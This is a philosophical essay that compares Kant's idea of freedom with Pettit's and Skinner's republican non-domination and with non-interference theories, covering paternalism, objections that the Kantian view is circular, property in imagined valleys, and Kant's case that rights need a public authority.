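Duties that affect only oneself fall outside right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In Kant's view, a man who drinks himself to death alone violates an ethical duty, but he takes nothing from anyone else, so nobody may force him to stop. Many libertarians reach the same result by arguing that people own themselves. *Self-Ownership and the Categorical Imperative* (2025) describes all versions of that idea as radically anti-paternalist and therefore permitting self-destructive behaviour. Kant doesn't regard the body as property that its owner may use up (6:270), so he can condemn the drinking while denying that the state may prevent it.

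Fahmy doubts that force is the best way to reduce self-harm. The share of American adults who said they smoked fell from 45 per cent in 1954 to 16.8 per cent in 2014, and Fahmy credits much of this decline to public education. But American governments also raised cigarette taxes and took cigarette advertising off television during those decades, so it's hard to tell how much education achieved by itself.

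Seat belt laws are a harder case, because many people who dislike paternalism support them. A Kantian can argue that the public may set terms for using public roads, or that crashes tie up ambulances other people need. These may be good reasons, but a large part of the laws' appeal is that seat belts keep drivers alive.

Kant's own test for laws complicates his case against paternal government. A public law is just, he says (8:297), if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if the actual people would refuse. A whole people could surely agree to wear seat belts. If that is enough, the test permits a law that makes people look after themselves, although Kant said a few pages earlier that nobody may compel them to be happy. He probably means that a law must both help to secure rights and be one that everybody could accept. That fits his example of a war tax, which is just if it falls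 on everyone proportionately and unjust if it exempts some landowners. But the seat-belt law would then have to be justified by its effects on the roads and the ambulance service, and a minister could use the ambulance argument to support a ban on mountaineering, where a Kantian would do better to charge mountaineers for their rescue.

### Subjects who agree to be looked after

Kant's argument that nobody can contract away all their rights also applies to people who want a paternal ruler. In the *Doctrine of Virtue* (6:454), he considers someone who willingly gives up his freedom and counts on a master's kindness. Kant asks whether this person commits the greatest rejection of his own humanity, and whether the master's care could really be beneficence. He doesn't answer, but Fahmy thinks the most plausible Kantian response is that the person does reject his humanity and that the master does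 him no real kindness.

If Kant's argument about churches also applies to government, a whole people can't accept permanent tutelage either. He argues that a people could not make a law fixing religious doctrines for ever, because it would stop their descendants from correcting mistakes. A law that appointed a permanent father for the nation would do the same on every subject. In the shepherd draft from *Drafts for Conflict of the Faculties*, Kant asks why no monarch has ever dared to say openly that he cares nothing for right and that his contented people should be satisfied with comfort. He answers that people honour right for its own sake. He may be right, but a monarch might keep quiet out of caution.

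Agreeing to limited help is different. Fahmy points out that if the smoker accepts her friend's offer to hide her cigarettes, the friend is no longer acting paternalistically. Similarly, a gambler can ask a casino to turn him away. If he later changes his mind and tries to enter, the casino must disregard either his current wish or his earlier request. A Kantian can treat the request as a contract that he may end by giving notice. A harder case is someone who hands over their diet to an adviser, then their finances, then their choice of friends, under separate agreements that they can cancel. Kant rules out giving up everything at once, but he offers no way to tell at which agreement the person stopped being their own master.

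## The republican position: freedom as non-domination, and where it differs from Kant's

Kant's complaint about the kind ruler resembles an older Roman idea about slavery. The Romans called a slave's owner a *dominus*, or master, and did not think a gentle master made a slave free. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner have developed this idea into a general theory of freedom, usually called republican after the Roman republic. On their view, you are unfree if someone else holds unchecked power to interfere in your choices, even if they never use it. Pettit calls the absence of such power non-domination.

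Skinner, in *Liberty as Independence* (2025), argues that English-speaking writers widely held the republican view of liberty until the late eighteenth century. By the early nineteenth, most thought liberty was only the absence of restraint. Other historians connect the change with the growth of commerce, but Skinner blames panic about democracy. The American and French revolutionaries had demanded liberty in the older sense, and British conservatives wanted a way to discredit the demand.

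Skinner argues that we have to know whether someone is a free person before we can ask whether they choose freely. A free person may remain one even if the law stops them from doing some particular thing. Someone with a master never chooses freely, because they do everything with the master's permission, even if the master never says so. Skinner admits that some early writers went too far in calling anyone under another's power a slave, which understated the special horror of chattel slavery.

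Skinner calls this liberty "independence", which is confusing because Kant uses the same word. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, prefers "independency" because "independence" can suggest needing nothing from anybody.

### Pettit's conditions

Pettit begins with a single choice, such as whether to criticise the government in a letter to a newspaper. Another person or organisation can interfere with the choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (for instance, by attaching a penalty), or misrepresenting it through lies or manipulation. A credible threat to do any of these also counts as interference.

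Domination requires only that someone has the power to interfere more or less at will. Suppose an employer may sack anyone who speaks out about politics, but chooses not to at election time. The staff can then speak only because the employer lets them. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares the options in a choice to doors. Even when every door is open, the chooser is unfree if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will.

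On Pettit's account, someone's power to interfere with you at will makes you unfree only if that person knows about it, but you don't have to know. If an official knew he could ruin you whenever he liked, you were unfree the whole time, even if you learned of his power only years later.

Niko Kolodny objects that nobody could ever be free on this definition, because the people around you could always band together against you. Pettit replies that until such a group forms, no agent has the power to interfere. But a café full of hostile racists does dominate a customer if each of them knows that the others would back him in telling the customer to get out. The reply is fair, though it makes your freedom depend heavily on what strangers know about each other, which can change within seconds.

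A free person needs an adequate range of undominated choices and adequate protection in making them, and both must be equal to other people's. Some of the person's other choices may still be dominated. The range consists of basic liberties such as speech, association, changing jobs and owning property under accepted rules. Everyone must be able to use these liberties at the same time, and the liberties must keep their appeal when everyone does. Pettit judges whether the range and the protection are adequate by an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Free people needn't be equally rich, so one may own a private plane while another takes the bus.

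### What the two views share

A Kantian could accept much of this. On both views, a slave with a kind master is unfree, and a good law against assault needn't make anyone less free. Both also set aside free will and self-control, so the shopkeeper who drinks away her takings may be as free as anyone in the political sense. Pettit describes Kant's independence as in effect the same as non-domination in a note to *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism* (2024).

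Love also regards the Kantian view as broadly republican, but thinks it differs from Pettit's in fundamental ways.

### A description or a moral relation

Pettit calls the dominator's power "arbitrary", which he uses without moral judgment to mean unchecked. Two people may disagree about whether landlords should be able to evict tenants without giving a reason, and still agree that a certain landlord can. On Pettit's definition, they can therefore agree that the tenant is unfree in this respect, even if they disagree about what the law should be. Love notes that a definition without moral premises would suit people with very different moral theories, and that governments could use it to make policy without first taking a moral side.

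Unlike republicans, Kantians can't separate the question of whether someone is free from the question of whether their rights are respected. For Kantians, calling someone unfree means that another person or the law violates their rights. If a landlord is entitled to evict a tenant, the tenant is still free, so people who disagree about whether the landlord has that right will also disagree about whether the tenant is free.

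Skinner is further from Kant on rights. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, Skinner (2025) suggests there may be good reasons to see fundamental rights as created by particular independent communities rather than as universal moral claims. A Kantian would ask what right slavery violated in a community that had never created a right against it. Skinner can say that the slaves there were unfree and that this was terrible, but it is hard to see how he could say they had a right to be free all along, which Kant says everyone has from birth.

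### Something to promote or a right

According to Love, Pettit treats non-domination as the one goal that political institutions should promote, so a government should aim for as little domination as possible. Suppose a government could break the gangs that control a district of ten thousand people by locking up fifty young men without trial. If this reduced domination overall, a government with only that goal would have a reason to do it. On the Kantian view, the fifty men have a right that no such gain can outweigh. Love argues that Pettit's framework can't give anyone a right to be free from a particular form of domination, and that people who want to claim such a right should become Kantians.

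Pettit would count locking up the fifty as a serious loss, because he wants everyone to have equal security and wants the rule of law to stop officials from singling people out. But he would still have to weigh that loss against others. He defends this kind of weighing in the paper on Forst, where he argues that people must give each other respect reliably, not just when it suits them, but that this good might give way in a catastrophe, such as when killing someone is the only way to save millions. He thinks we might say the same if respect were a right. Few people would let the millions die, and a Kantian who agrees with them has to explain the exception, while Pettit has to explain why it should start at millions and not at ten thousand.

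### What the state contributes

Cordelli (2024), in *The Privatized State*, a reply to critics of a book with the same title, says that republicans and Kantians also differ on what the state is for. Pettit has described the state as an unintended product of history that people can no more avoid than the laws of physics. They can use it to reduce domination, but it is valuable only as a tool. For Kantians, Cordelli says, freedom itself requires a state, because without public institutions everyone's rights are only provisional.

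Pettit narrows this gap in his latest paper, where he argues that laws protect people from domination as antibodies protect them from a disease. Being immune consists in having the antibodies, and in the same way being undominated consists in having the protection of law. Pettit also thinks people need law to define their basic liberties, although social norms can help defend them, as when a rich man leaves his neighbours alone because he would be ashamed not to.

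Pettit and Kant still differ over when people need a state. If a few households were equally strong and none could dominate another, Pettit would have much less reason to say they need a state, but Kant would still want one to settle who owns which field.

Cordelli also thinks that Kantians can defend democracy better than republicans can. Suppose a people votes for a constitution that lets a dictator rule for several years at a time, but keeps the power to revise it. Cordelli doubts that non-domination rules this out. She thinks that Kant's duty of rightful honour does, because citizens must not become mere means for those in power. But Pettit requires citizens to share control over the laws that a government makes, partly by challenging them in the courts, the media and the streets. If nobody could challenge the dictator until the next revision, he would dominate everyone until then, so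 Pettit can reject this constitution. Cordelli's other example, a computer that makes the rules, is harder for Pettit because only agents can dominate.

### Power and use

Pettit looks for a power to interfere, while Kantians look for a person whose means are subject to someone else's will. The two usually occur together, but not always. A man who ties a balloon to your toe while you sleep doesn't remove any of your options or deceive you about them, so on Pettit's definition he hasn't interfered with any of your choices. Pettit could say that the man had you at his mercy while you slept, but that would be just as true if he had sat nearby without touching you. A Kantian can explain why tying the balloon was wrong. Cordelli gives the more serious example of people who depend on gifts from a donor who can only add to their options.

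An employer who may sack staff for their opinions is a harder case for a Kantian. The wages are the employer's to offer or withhold. If either side may end the contract at any time, sacking a worker, like buying the last carton of milk, takes nothing that the other person had a right to. Love accepts that having uncontrolled power over someone doesn't always violate their right to freedom. Pettit can readily object that the workers need the employer's permission to speak their minds.

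A Kantian might argue that the legislature may forbid such sackings because citizens must be able to discuss their laws as equals. That is a good argument for a law, but it treats the worker's complaint as one about citizenship, and most workers in this position would say their complaint was about the boss.

### Forst's Kantian republicanism

The German philosopher Rainer Forst tries to put republican theory on a Kantian foundation. He starts from a right to justification: others may treat you, or subject you to institutions, only in ways they can justify to you. They must give reasons that nobody could reject without disregarding other people's needs and interests. The people affected must also be able to demand these reasons and judge them for themselves. Forst therefore thinks justice first requires democratic institutions in which people can do this, and only then a particular distribution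 of goods. He gives the worst off a qualified veto over economic arrangements that violate their basic standing as equals.

Forst objects that Pettit's free persons are passive, because institutions protect their choices without their having to do anything. Pettit replies that the eyeball test relies on the judgement of weaker people, who are best placed to say whether they have reason to be afraid. He adds that people are safe from their rulers only if they share control over the laws.

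Pettit also thinks he and Forst disagree mostly about what "arbitrary" means. Forst calls a power arbitrary if its holder can't justify it to the people under it, and Pettit calls it arbitrary if it is subject only to its holder's will. They agree that a power of the second sort is unjustifiable because it puts someone else in charge. Pettit concludes that the two theories may be "just notational variants" of one theory.

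This seems hasty, because the two definitions cover different cases. A parent's power over a small child is largely unchecked but easy to justify. A parliament under firm popular control could pass a pointless ban on flying kites. Nobody would have imposed the ban at will, but the parliament couldn't justify it to anyone who likes kites.

Pettit suspects that he and Forst have one real disagreement. Pettit thinks a democracy should choose certain arrangements because they would make people free. He suspects Forst thinks the arrangements make people free only once a democracy has chosen them, and because it did. If so, Forst is closer to Kantians such as Cordelli, who think public institutions partly constitute justice.

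### Two republican traditions

Pettit distinguishes two republican traditions and places Kant in the one he rejects. He calls the older one Italian-Atlantic, because it runs from Rome through Machiavelli to the seventeenth-century English republicans and the American founders. Its writers wanted citizens ready to contest what the government did, and a mixed constitution, in which several bodies share power and check each other. The other, which he calls Franco-German, begins with Rousseau and continues with Kant. Pettit notes that Rousseau kept the ideal of non-domination but rejected the mixed constitution in any form. Rousseau wanted the assembled people to make the laws as a single sovereign. Kant shared Rousseau's doubts about giving a separate body the power to control the sovereign, since that body would then be the real sovereign.

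Pettit objects that a single sovereign, even a whole people, may turn on some of its members and leave them nobody to appeal to. In his version, the people elect and challenge governments only through fixed procedures, none of which lets them act together against one citizen. He compares them to drivers, who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan to attack cyclists. The comparison is a little too comforting, because voters can elect a government that promises to persecute a minority. The minority's safety then depends on courts and other checks that the government can't remove.

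Kant argued for separating the executive from the legislature, and he defended the subjects' freedom to criticise their ruler in print (8:304). Many Kantians now go further. Love, for example, argues that the right to freedom requires a democracy whose constitution protects innate rights, although Kant arguably didn't think so. Kantians who take this view could accept most of the institutions Pettit wants.

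### Four cases

| Case | Pettit's view | Kantian view |
|---|---|---|
| A master who never interferes | The slave is unfree. | The slave is unfree. |
| An assault by an equal | The attacker dominates the victim for a moment, but the victim may still be a free person. | The attacker violates the victim's freedom. |
| A parent and a small child | The parent has largely unchecked power, but the ideal of the free person is mainly for adults. | The child's freedom is intact if the parent acts for the child's benefit. |
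| A stronger neighbour whom the law restrains | The weaker neighbour is free if the protection is good enough. | The weaker neighbour is free if the law secures both neighbours' rights equally. |

Both views hold that a master's goodwill does not make his slave free, but for different reasons. Pettit objects to the master's power, while a Kantian objects to his claim that the slave's abilities are his to direct. Pettit gives the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband has power over her under the law and customs of the time. In his view, she would be unfree even if her husband were entirely well disposed toward her and regretted having that power. The two views might disagree about a slave who escapes to a place where her owner can never reach her. On Pettit's definition, her owner no longer dominates her, but a Kantian would say that the laws that still make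 her his property violate her right to freedom.

Assault is an awkward case for republicans. Love points out that domination isn't a natural description of it, whereas a Kantian can say directly that the attacker violated the victim's right to their own body. Pettit replies that a mugger does dominate, because a chance opportunity gives him power for a moment, though some republicans disagree. But this reply locates the wrong in having the opportunity, which other people in the street may also have had without using it. Pettit can add that the mugger interfered and they didn't. Even so, on his account of free persons, a crime victim remains free if the law protects them as well as it protects everyone else. That is a sensible view of the victim's standing in society, but it explains little about what the mugger did wrong.

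Parents are a problem for any definition of domination without moral premises, because they can remove, replace and misrepresent a small child's options mostly at will. Love reports that critics accuse republicans of relying on hidden moral premises when they deny that this is domination. Pettit limits the promise of free status to "at least" adult, able-minded and fairly permanent residents. This sets the case of children aside but doesn't explain when a parent's power becomes objectionable. Kant's rule that parents may not use their children does explain it. Under that rule, a father may make his son practise the violin for the boy's own good, but not to collect money from passers-by.

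The stronger neighbour could still knock you down, but under effective laws he can't do it with impunity. For Pettit, that protection is enough if it lets you look him in the eye without good reason to be afraid. A Kantian doesn't regard the neighbour's strength as a wrong, because being weaker than someone doesn't put him in charge of you. If there were no such laws, Pettit would say the neighbour dominates you, while a Kantian would say nobody has the authority to settle or enforce your rights against each other.

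### Measuring freedom and trusting the law

Republicans can object that Kant's idea is no use for measuring how free people are. A researcher comparing tenants in two countries, for example, might want to count the landlords who can evict at will. Love concedes that the Kantian concept can't be used to measure freedom without moral commitments.

Pettit's concept is better suited to the task but still hard to use. The landlord may have the power permanently or only this month, and using it may have no bad consequences for him or serious ones. Pettit lists five ways such power varies, and he avoids having to add them up by asking instead whether people have the status of free persons. But the answer depends on which liberties people need to live well in their society and how much protection is adequate, and people with different values will disagree about both. So his account of the free person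 probably relies on moral premises, even if his definition of domination in a single choice does not.

Another republican reply is that Kantians trust the law too much, since good laws can seem enough to secure freedom if freedom means that others respect your rights. Pettit argues that people can dominate each other through gossip, bullying and mockery that the law can't usefully control, and that laws work only if citizens are brave enough to assert their rights. A Kantian can agree that citizens need to be brave, since rightful honour requires it. But gossip that is true takes nothing that belongs to its victim, so it is hard to see how it could violate her Kantian freedom, even if it makes her miserable.

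Pettit isn't entirely consistent about whether law is enough to prevent domination. In 2024 he wrote that law can't give people an undominated status on its own, but in the 2026 paper he writes that laws are both necessary and sufficient to protect citizens from domination by each other. Perhaps he now means only laws that actually restrain the powerful. If nobody on a street dares to report the strongest neighbour, he dominates the others however good the laws are on paper.

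## Freedom as non-interference, and the charge that the Kantian view is circular

Pettit wants people who disagree about rights to be able to agree on who is unfree. An older and simpler view also allows this. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1959) wrote that we normally call people free to the degree that "no man or body of men" interferes with what they do. On this view, the fewer things other people stop a shopkeeper from doing, the freer she is, whoever those people are and whether or not they have a right to stop her.

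Isaiah Berlin called freedom as non-interference "negative freedom." He contrasted it with positive freedom, or control over one's own life, which he thought rulers could easily abuse. Someone who craves a cigarette but also wants to catch a train seems to have a rational self and a lower one. A ruler can then claim to free her by forcing her to do what her rational self would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), defenders of negative freedom block this argument by denying that freedom depends on desires. On their view, you are free to do something if nobody would prevent it, whether or not you want to. A slave therefore can't become free just by learning to want only what his master allows.

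Berlin used Kant's ethics as a prime example of positive freedom. Love replies that Kant's political theory rules out forcing people to govern themselves rationally, so Kant and Berlin agree on this point.

### Freedom as a matter of fact

The philosopher Ian Carter has developed negative freedom into something people could measure. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* that your freedom depends on which actions others would prevent if you tried them, how probably they would do so, and which actions you could perform together. For example, a worker may be able to insult the boss on Monday or collect a wage on Friday, but not both. Carter and Shnayderman borrow an image from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who compared choices to railway points that lead either to a main line with many branches or into a siding.

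Defenders of negative freedom can explain the case of the kind master better than republicans often allow. The master's slave may be able to do many things today, but he could do far fewer if he stopped flattering the master, who may also lose his temper or sell him. So on their view the slave is much less free than other people. He would be almost as free as they are only if the master, while refusing to release him now, were extremely unlikely ever to interfere with him, sell him or die without arranging his release. Republicans and Kantians think he would be unfree even then. This is a real disagreement, but no actual master has been like this.

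Carter and Shnayderman also compare two people living under the Patriot Act, an American security law. Joe is a white Christian who sells insurance in rural South Dakota, and Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who studies nuclear physics. The law gives officials the same powers over both men, but officials are far more likely to use them on Musa. Under a theory based only on what officials could do, the two men would be equally unfree, whereas Carter can say that Musa has lost more freedom.

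None of this requires a prior view about rights. If someone with no money tries to carry a jacket out of a shop, the shopkeeper will probably stop him. Many theorists conclude that poverty reduces his freedom, and they needn't first decide whether the shopkeeper deserves to own the jacket. Libertarians and socialists can therefore use the same concept. For Carter and Shnayderman, its main purpose is to let people find out how much freedom different systems of rights would leave, and then argue about which system to have. The drawback is that every enforced law takes away some freedom, so governments are always trading some people's freedom for other people's.

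### Valentini's circle

Kantians work in the opposite order, because they want freedom to explain which rights people have. Valentini argues that it can't, since nobody can tell whether a person is independent without already knowing that person's rights. The argument has five steps:

1. All other rights rest on the right to freedom.
2. The right to freedom is the right to be your own master, independent of the will of others.
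3. You are independent if you can use your own means for your own purposes, and others are reliably unable to hinder you.
4. Your own means and purposes are the ones you have a right to.
5. So a right to freedom only entitles you to do, unhindered, what your other rights already allow.

If Ripstein dropped step 4 and said that your means are whatever you happen to have, police who stopped a burglar would violate the burglar's freedom, because he is using his own strength for his own purposes. The theory would also protect whatever people currently hold, however they got it. Because people's actual purposes conflict, no society could respect everyone's right at once.

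Valentini finds the same hidden assumption in Ripstein's claim that a shop may open next door to another and take its customers. The new shop does no wrong if people are entitled to whatever they gain by free exchange. But John Rawls thought that free exchange could lead to such large inequalities that the state would have to correct them. We have to settle that dispute before we can say whether the new shop wrongs its neighbour. Sangiovanni argues similarly in *Rights, Freedom, and Dependence* that, on Ripstein's account, using power over people makes them unfree only if it violates a right they already had.

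Valentini also thinks Ripstein's definition has strange results. It implies that a justly imprisoned thief has lost no freedom, and that just taxes never reduce anyone's freedom. Ripstein doesn't always use "freedom" in this sense. He says that rescuers who use force on a kidnapper coerce him, and that to coerce people is to limit their freedom. Since the kidnapper had no right to hold his victim, "freedom" here seems to mean the kidnapper's ability to do as he likes.

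Love answers this part of the objection well by treating the Kantian idea as one of several legitimate ideas of freedom. A Kantian can then say both that the thief in prison is unfree in the ordinary sense and that nobody has violated his right to freedom. But Kantians have to make clear which sense they are using, and Ripstein's remark about the kidnapper shows how easy it is to confuse the two.

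To escape the circle, Valentini suggests replacing the right to independence with a right to a certain amount of freedom. We would first define freedom without mentioning rights, then argue separately about how much of it each person should have, which might be an equal share or just enough. This would avoid the circularity, but Ripstein could hardly accept it, because it would require a way of measuring freedom and would turn his theory into another account of how to distribute something, which he was trying to avoid.

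### If the state decides what is mine

Ebels-Duggan (2011), in *Arthur Ripstein Force and Freedom*, raises a related objection. Kantians say people need a state to settle who owns what. But if your freedom consists in controlling what is yours, and the state decides what is yours, any assignment of property seems to secure everyone's freedom as long as the state enforces it.

Three imaginary valleys have different property laws. In the first, the law gives all the land to one family, and everyone else rents from them. In the second, each household owns a plot. In the third, nobody may own land. If the courts in each valley do their job, nobody uses what belongs to someone else without permission, so on the Kantian view the people in all three seem equally free. This is more damaging than a circular definition, because it means that freedom gives nobody a reason to object to any property law.

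The same difficulty arises over whether there should be property at all. Kant holds that it must be possible to own things you aren't holding, such as an apple you have put down. Ripstein argues that your owning the apple doesn't deprive others of anything that was theirs. Ebels-Duggan replies that a ban on owning apples wouldn't deprive anyone of what was theirs either.

She prefers a factual definition, on which you are free if you can move your body in pursuit of your ends without other people hindering you. Property then has a clear purpose, because you could hardly bake a loaf or build a house if anyone could take whatever you put down. Having to leave other people's things alone is a much smaller hindrance.

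Japa Pallikkathayil accepts Ebels-Duggan's main objections to Ripstein but rejects this alternative. Property may help a baker, but a nomadic hunter-gatherer might meet fewer hindrances if nobody owned anything. To conclude that property makes people freer overall, we have to give the baker's ends more weight than the nomad's, and freedom provides no reason to do that. Hart made a similar point about Rawls's claim that rules of order in a debate restrict liberty for the sake of liberty. Such rules leave anyone who mainly wants to interrupt worse off, and Hart replied that they give speakers a more valuable liberty rather than a greater one.

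This is a strong objection to Ebels-Duggan's definition, but Carter can partly avoid it. He proposes to assess which sets of actions are physically possible for people, whatever ends those actions serve. The baker and the nomad could then, in principle, agree on a total, but both might ask why they should want a higher one.

### Love's dilemma

Carter answers that having more choices gives us more impact on the world. Love doubts that this impact is what people care about when they care about freedom. Non-interference theorists want a definition of freedom that is purely factual, fits our intuitions, and can serve as a foundation for morality, but Love argues that they can't have all three.

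Some theorists keep the intuitions by bringing in morality. The libertarian Robert Nozick counts interference as a loss of freedom only if it stops you from doing what you have a right to do. Restraining an attacker then doesn't make him unfree, which sounds right, but freedom can no longer explain why people have the rights they do. Other theorists bring in morality less openly, by counting only obstacles that someone else is responsible for. If a landslide blocks your road, your freedom may depend on whether the council should have shored up the hillside. In Love's view, a definition like this also relies on the moral theory it was supposed to support.

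Carter's definition avoids the charge of circularity by leaving morality out. But it makes freedom a matter of how many options people have, and Love notes that even some defenders find it puzzling that having more options should be good in itself. Critics add that having too many can be a burden. Carter also concedes that the link between slavery and unfreedom is "a contingent one", whereas most people think a slave is unfree simply because he is a slave.

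The dilemma is a good reason to doubt that any one definition can do everything these theorists want, but not to stop measuring interference. Carter's concession about slavery is also less significant than it sounds, because it matters only for a master who would almost never use his power.

Love's Kantian view and Nozick's both define freedom in terms of rights, but Love argues that they differ because the Kantian view is moral without being "moralized". Nozick starts with interference in general and then uses a separate list of rights to decide which interference limits freedom. Kantians start with a single right, by which each person directs their own will and nobody else's, and say that people are free when others respect it. They don't need a separate list, so they aren't assuming what they set out to prove.

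This works for a case like assault, since a right to direct other people's bodies couldn't belong to everyone. It doesn't determine who owns the land in the valleys. Love agrees, and says that people must settle such rights together through democratic institutions. Ripstein's reply to Valentini in *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy* was similar. Both avoid the circle by deriving fewer rights directly from freedom, but they then face Ebels-Duggan's question about what limits the state when it settles the rest.

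### Starting from the body

Pallikkathayil begins her defence by admitting that the concept of freedom has little content. To be free is to have effective rights against other people, but this definition doesn't tell us which rights. She therefore claims that the idea of freedom wouldn't apply at all to people without rights over their bodies, rather than that they would be less free. If you were just one of the things I might use, anything you called yours would be mine. So if people are to have any rights, they must have some rights over their bodies.

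This is a better foundation than Ripstein's argument about property because it doesn't depend on showing that a world with these rights is freer than a world without them. It leaves some details open, such as whether frightening someone into a fall violates their rights. But everyone must start with the same rights, so no single person can claim the authority to settle such questions. Pallikkathayil concludes that people need a state in which they really share the power to make law.

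That requirement limits the laws they may make. Citizens can't do their job as legislators unless they can speak and meet freely and have food, water and shelter. They may also need schooling, and Pallikkathayil justifies public roads in the same way. So a property law that left the tenants in the first valley to starve would be inconsistent with their right to freedom, even if the courts enforced it perfectly.

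The argument here rests mainly on equality, as Pallikkathayil acknowledges. A Kantian is entitled to appeal to equality, since Kant's innate right is a right to freedom under a universal law. The argument from citizenship is less satisfying. On that argument, people must have food so that they can legislate, which is an odd reason, particularly for toddlers, who are too young to legislate. It also doesn't cover tenants who have enough to eat and can read and vote, but still live entirely on another family's land.

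### A morally neutral kind of independence

Valentini later tried, with Christian List, to keep the attractive part of independence without the moral part. Their paper *Freedom as independence* (2016) defines freedom as the robust absence of relevant constraints on action. The absence is robust if the constraints would also be absent in nearby possible situations, such as one in which the master's mood changed. According to *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016), they arrived at this definition by sorting theories of freedom in two ways.

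| | All relevant constraints count | Morally justified constraints don't count |
|---|---|---|
| **Constraints must be absent in fact** | Non-interference | The theories of Nozick and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin |
| **Constraints must be robustly absent** | List and Valentini's independence | Non-domination |

List and Valentini want a definition that picks out the constraints that need justification and stays close to ordinary speech. Slavery needs justification even if the master never interferes, and so does prison even if the prisoner is guilty. Most people would also call both the slave and the prisoner unfree. Only the definition in the lower left of the table counts both as unfree.

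Pettit would object to his place in the table, since he says "arbitrary" has no moral meaning. In the version List and Valentini discuss, an arbitrary power is one that doesn't follow people's declared interests. They reply that almost every democratic law goes against somebody's declared interests. Taxes, for example, go against the declared interests of people who would rather not pay them. Pettit can avoid calling all these laws arbitrary only by deciding that some interests are more legitimate than others, which is a moral judgement.

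Carter and Shnayderman argue that nobody could ever be free in List and Valentini's sense. In their example, Mark falls asleep beside his wife, who could easily stab him with a kitchen knife. She almost certainly won't, just as a kind master almost certainly won't interfere with his slave. If the mere possibility of interference makes the slave unfree, it also makes Mark unfree, along with anyone who crosses a road in front of a driver. List and Valentini might reply that only legally permitted interference counts, but the law permits Mark's wife to get to the bathroom before him and his neighbour to mow the lawn while he is trying to nap. The obvious solution is to consider how likely the interference is, but that would bring their definition much closer to Carter's.

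List and Valentini's idea of independence differs from Kant's, although the two share a name. Love says they are incompatible, because Kantian independence is a rightful relation between people and can't be described in neutral terms. When the officer takes what the shopkeeper owes from her till, List and Valentini would say the shopkeeper loses some freedom, perhaps for a good reason, while a Kantian would say her right to freedom is intact. Mark is also free in the Kantian sense, because a knife in the drawer takes nothing from him.

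### The part of the charge that survives

Valentini's objection fails when applied to the body, because we can see that the gunman wronged the dancer without knowing who owns the land. The objection is correct about land, money and other things outside the body, as Love and Pallikkathayil largely concede by leaving such things to public law.

Ebels-Duggan's objection therefore still applies, but to fewer cases. Kantians can reject a property law that makes some people slaves, or one that a single person imposes on everyone else. If Pallikkathayil is right, they can also reject one that leaves citizens too hungry to take part in politics. But they haven't yet explained what, if anything, is wrong with the first valley when the tenants are well fed and vote.

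A successful answer would have to find the fault in the relation between the family and its tenants. It might show that people who can't stand anywhere without the family's permission have the family as their master. It couldn't appeal to the tenants' comfort or their fair share of the land, because that would concede Valentini's claim that a separate theory of justice is needed to decide the case. It would also have to explain how the family differs from the customer who bought the last carton of milk, who also kept for himself something that other people wanted to use.

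## Why Kant thinks rights need a public authority

Kantians leave questions about land to public law because they think no private person can answer them for anyone else. Suppose Ada and Ben live on either side of an unfenced field that nobody has ever owned, in a place with no government. They are honest and like each other. One spring Ada digs the field over, plants beans, and tells Ben that it is now hers. Kant thinks Ben can't have an enforceable duty to keep his goats off it until there is a public authority over them both.

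Hobbes and Locke also argued that people should leave the state of nature, a situation without government, but they relied on human failings such as bias and limited knowledge. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) argues that Kant's reasons don't depend on anyone's failings. They apply "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be" (6:312). Earlier, in his 1784 lectures, Kant had said that people wouldn't need a state if they were just by nature and all had the same insight into right.

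### From an apple to a field

If Ada is holding an apple, Ben can't take it without pulling it out of her hand, which would violate her right to her own body. If she puts it down and goes indoors, he can pick it up without touching her. In *Private right*, the first part of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says that something outside me is mine only if another person's use of it could wrong me even when I don't have it with me. He therefore distinguishes physical possession from merely rightful possession. If Ada owns a field, her possession of it is almost entirely rightful, since she can stand on only a small part of it at a time.

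Kant argues that it must be possible to own things such as fields, a claim he calls a postulate. People are able to use fields, and a rule that put them beyond anyone's rightful use would limit freedom without a reason based on freedom. Ebels-Duggan raises the serious objection that a ban on ownership takes nothing from anyone. Even if she is right, the next part of Kant's argument still matters, because it applies to any rule about who may use what.

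At 6:258 Kant divides acquiring a thing into three steps. Ada must take control of the field, give a sign that she means to keep others off it, and do both under a law of the general will that binds everyone to respect her choice. She can take the first two steps alone, by digging and putting up a notice, but she can't make the law alone.

### Why Ada can't bind Ben by herself

Before Ada planted her beans, Ben could graze his goats on the field. If her claim is good, he now has a duty to keep them off, even while she is asleep, and she has given him this duty without asking him. Kant denies that she can do this, because her will is unilateral, the will of one private person, and can't make law for anyone else. Even if she leaves Ben plenty of other good land, as Locke required, he can still object to her deciding what his duties are.

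The philosopher A. John Simmons, who defends a view like Locke's, thinks people give each other duties in this way all the time, by making wills, registering patents, taking over a public tennis court, or buying rare stamps that other collectors were saving up for. Ripstein replies that wills, patents and public courts already depend on public institutions. The stamp collector gives nobody a new duty, because the others already had to leave the stamp alone when somebody else owned it. They have only lost the chance to buy it, like a customer who arrives after someone else has bought the last carton of milk.

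A follower of Locke can answer that Ben's duty isn't new either. Perhaps everyone always has a duty to respect whatever others are the first to take, and Ada's beans only show where that duty applies. Similarly, if she moves to a new spot, Ben's existing duty not to push her applies there, and nobody thinks she has legislated for him. A Kantian has to reply that reason doesn't supply a detailed enough rule for taking things. It doesn't settle whether people take a field by walking round it, fencing it or planting it, or how much land a few rows of beans secure. Somebody has to choose, and if Ada does, she is legislating for Ben.

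Ripstein finds the same difficulty in other accounts of property. The natural lawyers Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf thought that people originally owned the earth in common and agreed to divide it. Even if people did make such an agreement, they would have needed authority to bind Ben, who wasn't there. Other writers treat property as a convention that makes everybody better off in the long run. But nobody may force you to take part in an arrangement merely because you benefit from it.

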